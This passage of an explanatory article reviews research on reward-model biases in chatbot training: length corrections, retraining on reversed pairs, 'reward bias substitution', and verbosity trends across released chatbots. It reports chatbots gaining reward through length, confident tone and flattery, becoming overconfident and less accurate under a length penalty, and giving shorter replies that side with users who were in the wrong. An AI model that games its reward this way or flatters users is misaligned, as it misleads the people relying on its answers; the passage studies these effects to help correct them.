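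Raters chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The table shows how often reward models built on two language models predicted the raters' choice.

| Reward model | All pairs | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
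| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When raters chose the shorter answer, the ordinary Gemma model was right less than half the time. The correction made both reward models much more even but barely changed their overall accuracy, so a developer looking only at that measure would have seen almost no reason to adopt it.

Zhao and colleagues also trained chatbots on 8,000 pairs that they had relabelled with each reward model. For the chatbot based on Qwen, the correction cut the average answer from 254 to 174 tokens and raised its length-controlled win rate against the starting chatbot from 58.6% to 62.2%. A fixed length penalty gave a win rate of 57.7%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so they do not directly show that people would prefer the shorter answers. Zhao and colleagues question whether removing all correlation with length is the right goal, since people often have good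 reasons to want detail.

### Retraining on reversed pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to teach reward models that traits such as padding and jargon do not make an answer better. They took pairs from a reward model's training data in which neither answer had a given trait, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that raters had rejected. In the new pair, the rejected answer is the one with the trait, which reverses the association in the original data. The method needs no new human labels because raters had already rejected the answer that GPT-4o rewrote.

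After retraining, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average difference between people and reward models in how often they chose the version with more of the trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Results varied widely between traits, which the averages don't show. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vague answers and 17.1 points for jargon, but only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting. Before retraining, the models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and structured answers about as often. Training them against these two traits moved their choices further from people's.

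For sycophancy, moving away from people's choices might be desirable if people were choosing flattery over a better answer. But the raters had no consistent preference for flattery in these pairs, so the retrained models had little bias to correct. The trial therefore best supports using the method for traits that reward models favour much more than people do. It doesn't show that the method can remove people's own biases.

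### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A correction can succeed on the trait it targets and still make the chatbot worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Traits such as length and confident tone correlate with each other and with quality, so a chatbot that can no longer gain reward from one may gain it from another.

They demonstrated the effect by training Llama 3.2 3B with a published reward model and a length penalty:

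adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers trained chatbots with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. When λ is 8, an answer that is 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
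| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and answered fewer open questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the changes.

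The mechanism is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which already tends to lower reward-model scores. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a reward model scored hedged openings far below plain ones. The fall in accuracy could have a separate cause, such as shorter responses leaving less room to work towards an answer. The experiment used only one small chatbot and one reward model.

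The length penalty did not significantly change how often the chatbot gave in when users challenged it, but in other settings, rewarding brevity could also reward siding with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight chatbots to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the chatbot and the post.

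Ordinary tests of reward models can miss these side effects. Lamparth and colleagues applied an earlier length correction to five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and in three of these the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. When the researchers used the corrected models to pick the best of several drafts, the length-controlled win rate fell for two models and rose for two others.

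They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. The outcome depends partly on which answers the starting chatbot tends to produce, and training changes those answers. They therefore recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different chatbots, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published works on corrections they reviewed reported enough of this evidence. Zhao and colleagues did test trained chatbots but did not report changes in confidence or sycophancy.

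### How verbose released chatbots became

Companies rarely publish which corrections they use, but their chatbots' answers show how much their behavior has changed. Findeis and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same 500 prompts and had an AI judge compare each answer with GPT-4o's. The table gives the strength of each trait, which is positive if the model showed more of it than GPT-4o did.

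| Model | More verbose | More confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.74 | +0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.38 | +0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.59 | +0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | +0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.09 | +0.20 |

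If the judge saw a difference on every prompt, a strength of −0.85 means GPT-5.1-Chat gave the less verbose answer more than 92% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the more verbose answer about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so about 55% of the time. These figures don't measure how many words the answers differed by.

OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat was more verbose than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1-Chat was much less verbose than GPT-4o. Google's models stayed well above GPT-4o in verbosity, and Anthropic's last three stayed close to it. Developers can therefore differ widely on a trait that raters commonly favour, and one company can reverse direction between releases.

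The figures for confidence are less reliable, because a second AI judge rated GPT-5.1-Chat as much more confident than GPT-4o. The main judge was a Gemini model, but Findeis and colleagues found that any bias towards Gemini models was too small to change the overall pattern.

The cause of each change is unknown. OpenAI may have corrected its reward models, changed the instructions to its raters, or decided that shorter answers made a better or cheaper product. Any of these could produce shorter answers without changing what raters prefer.
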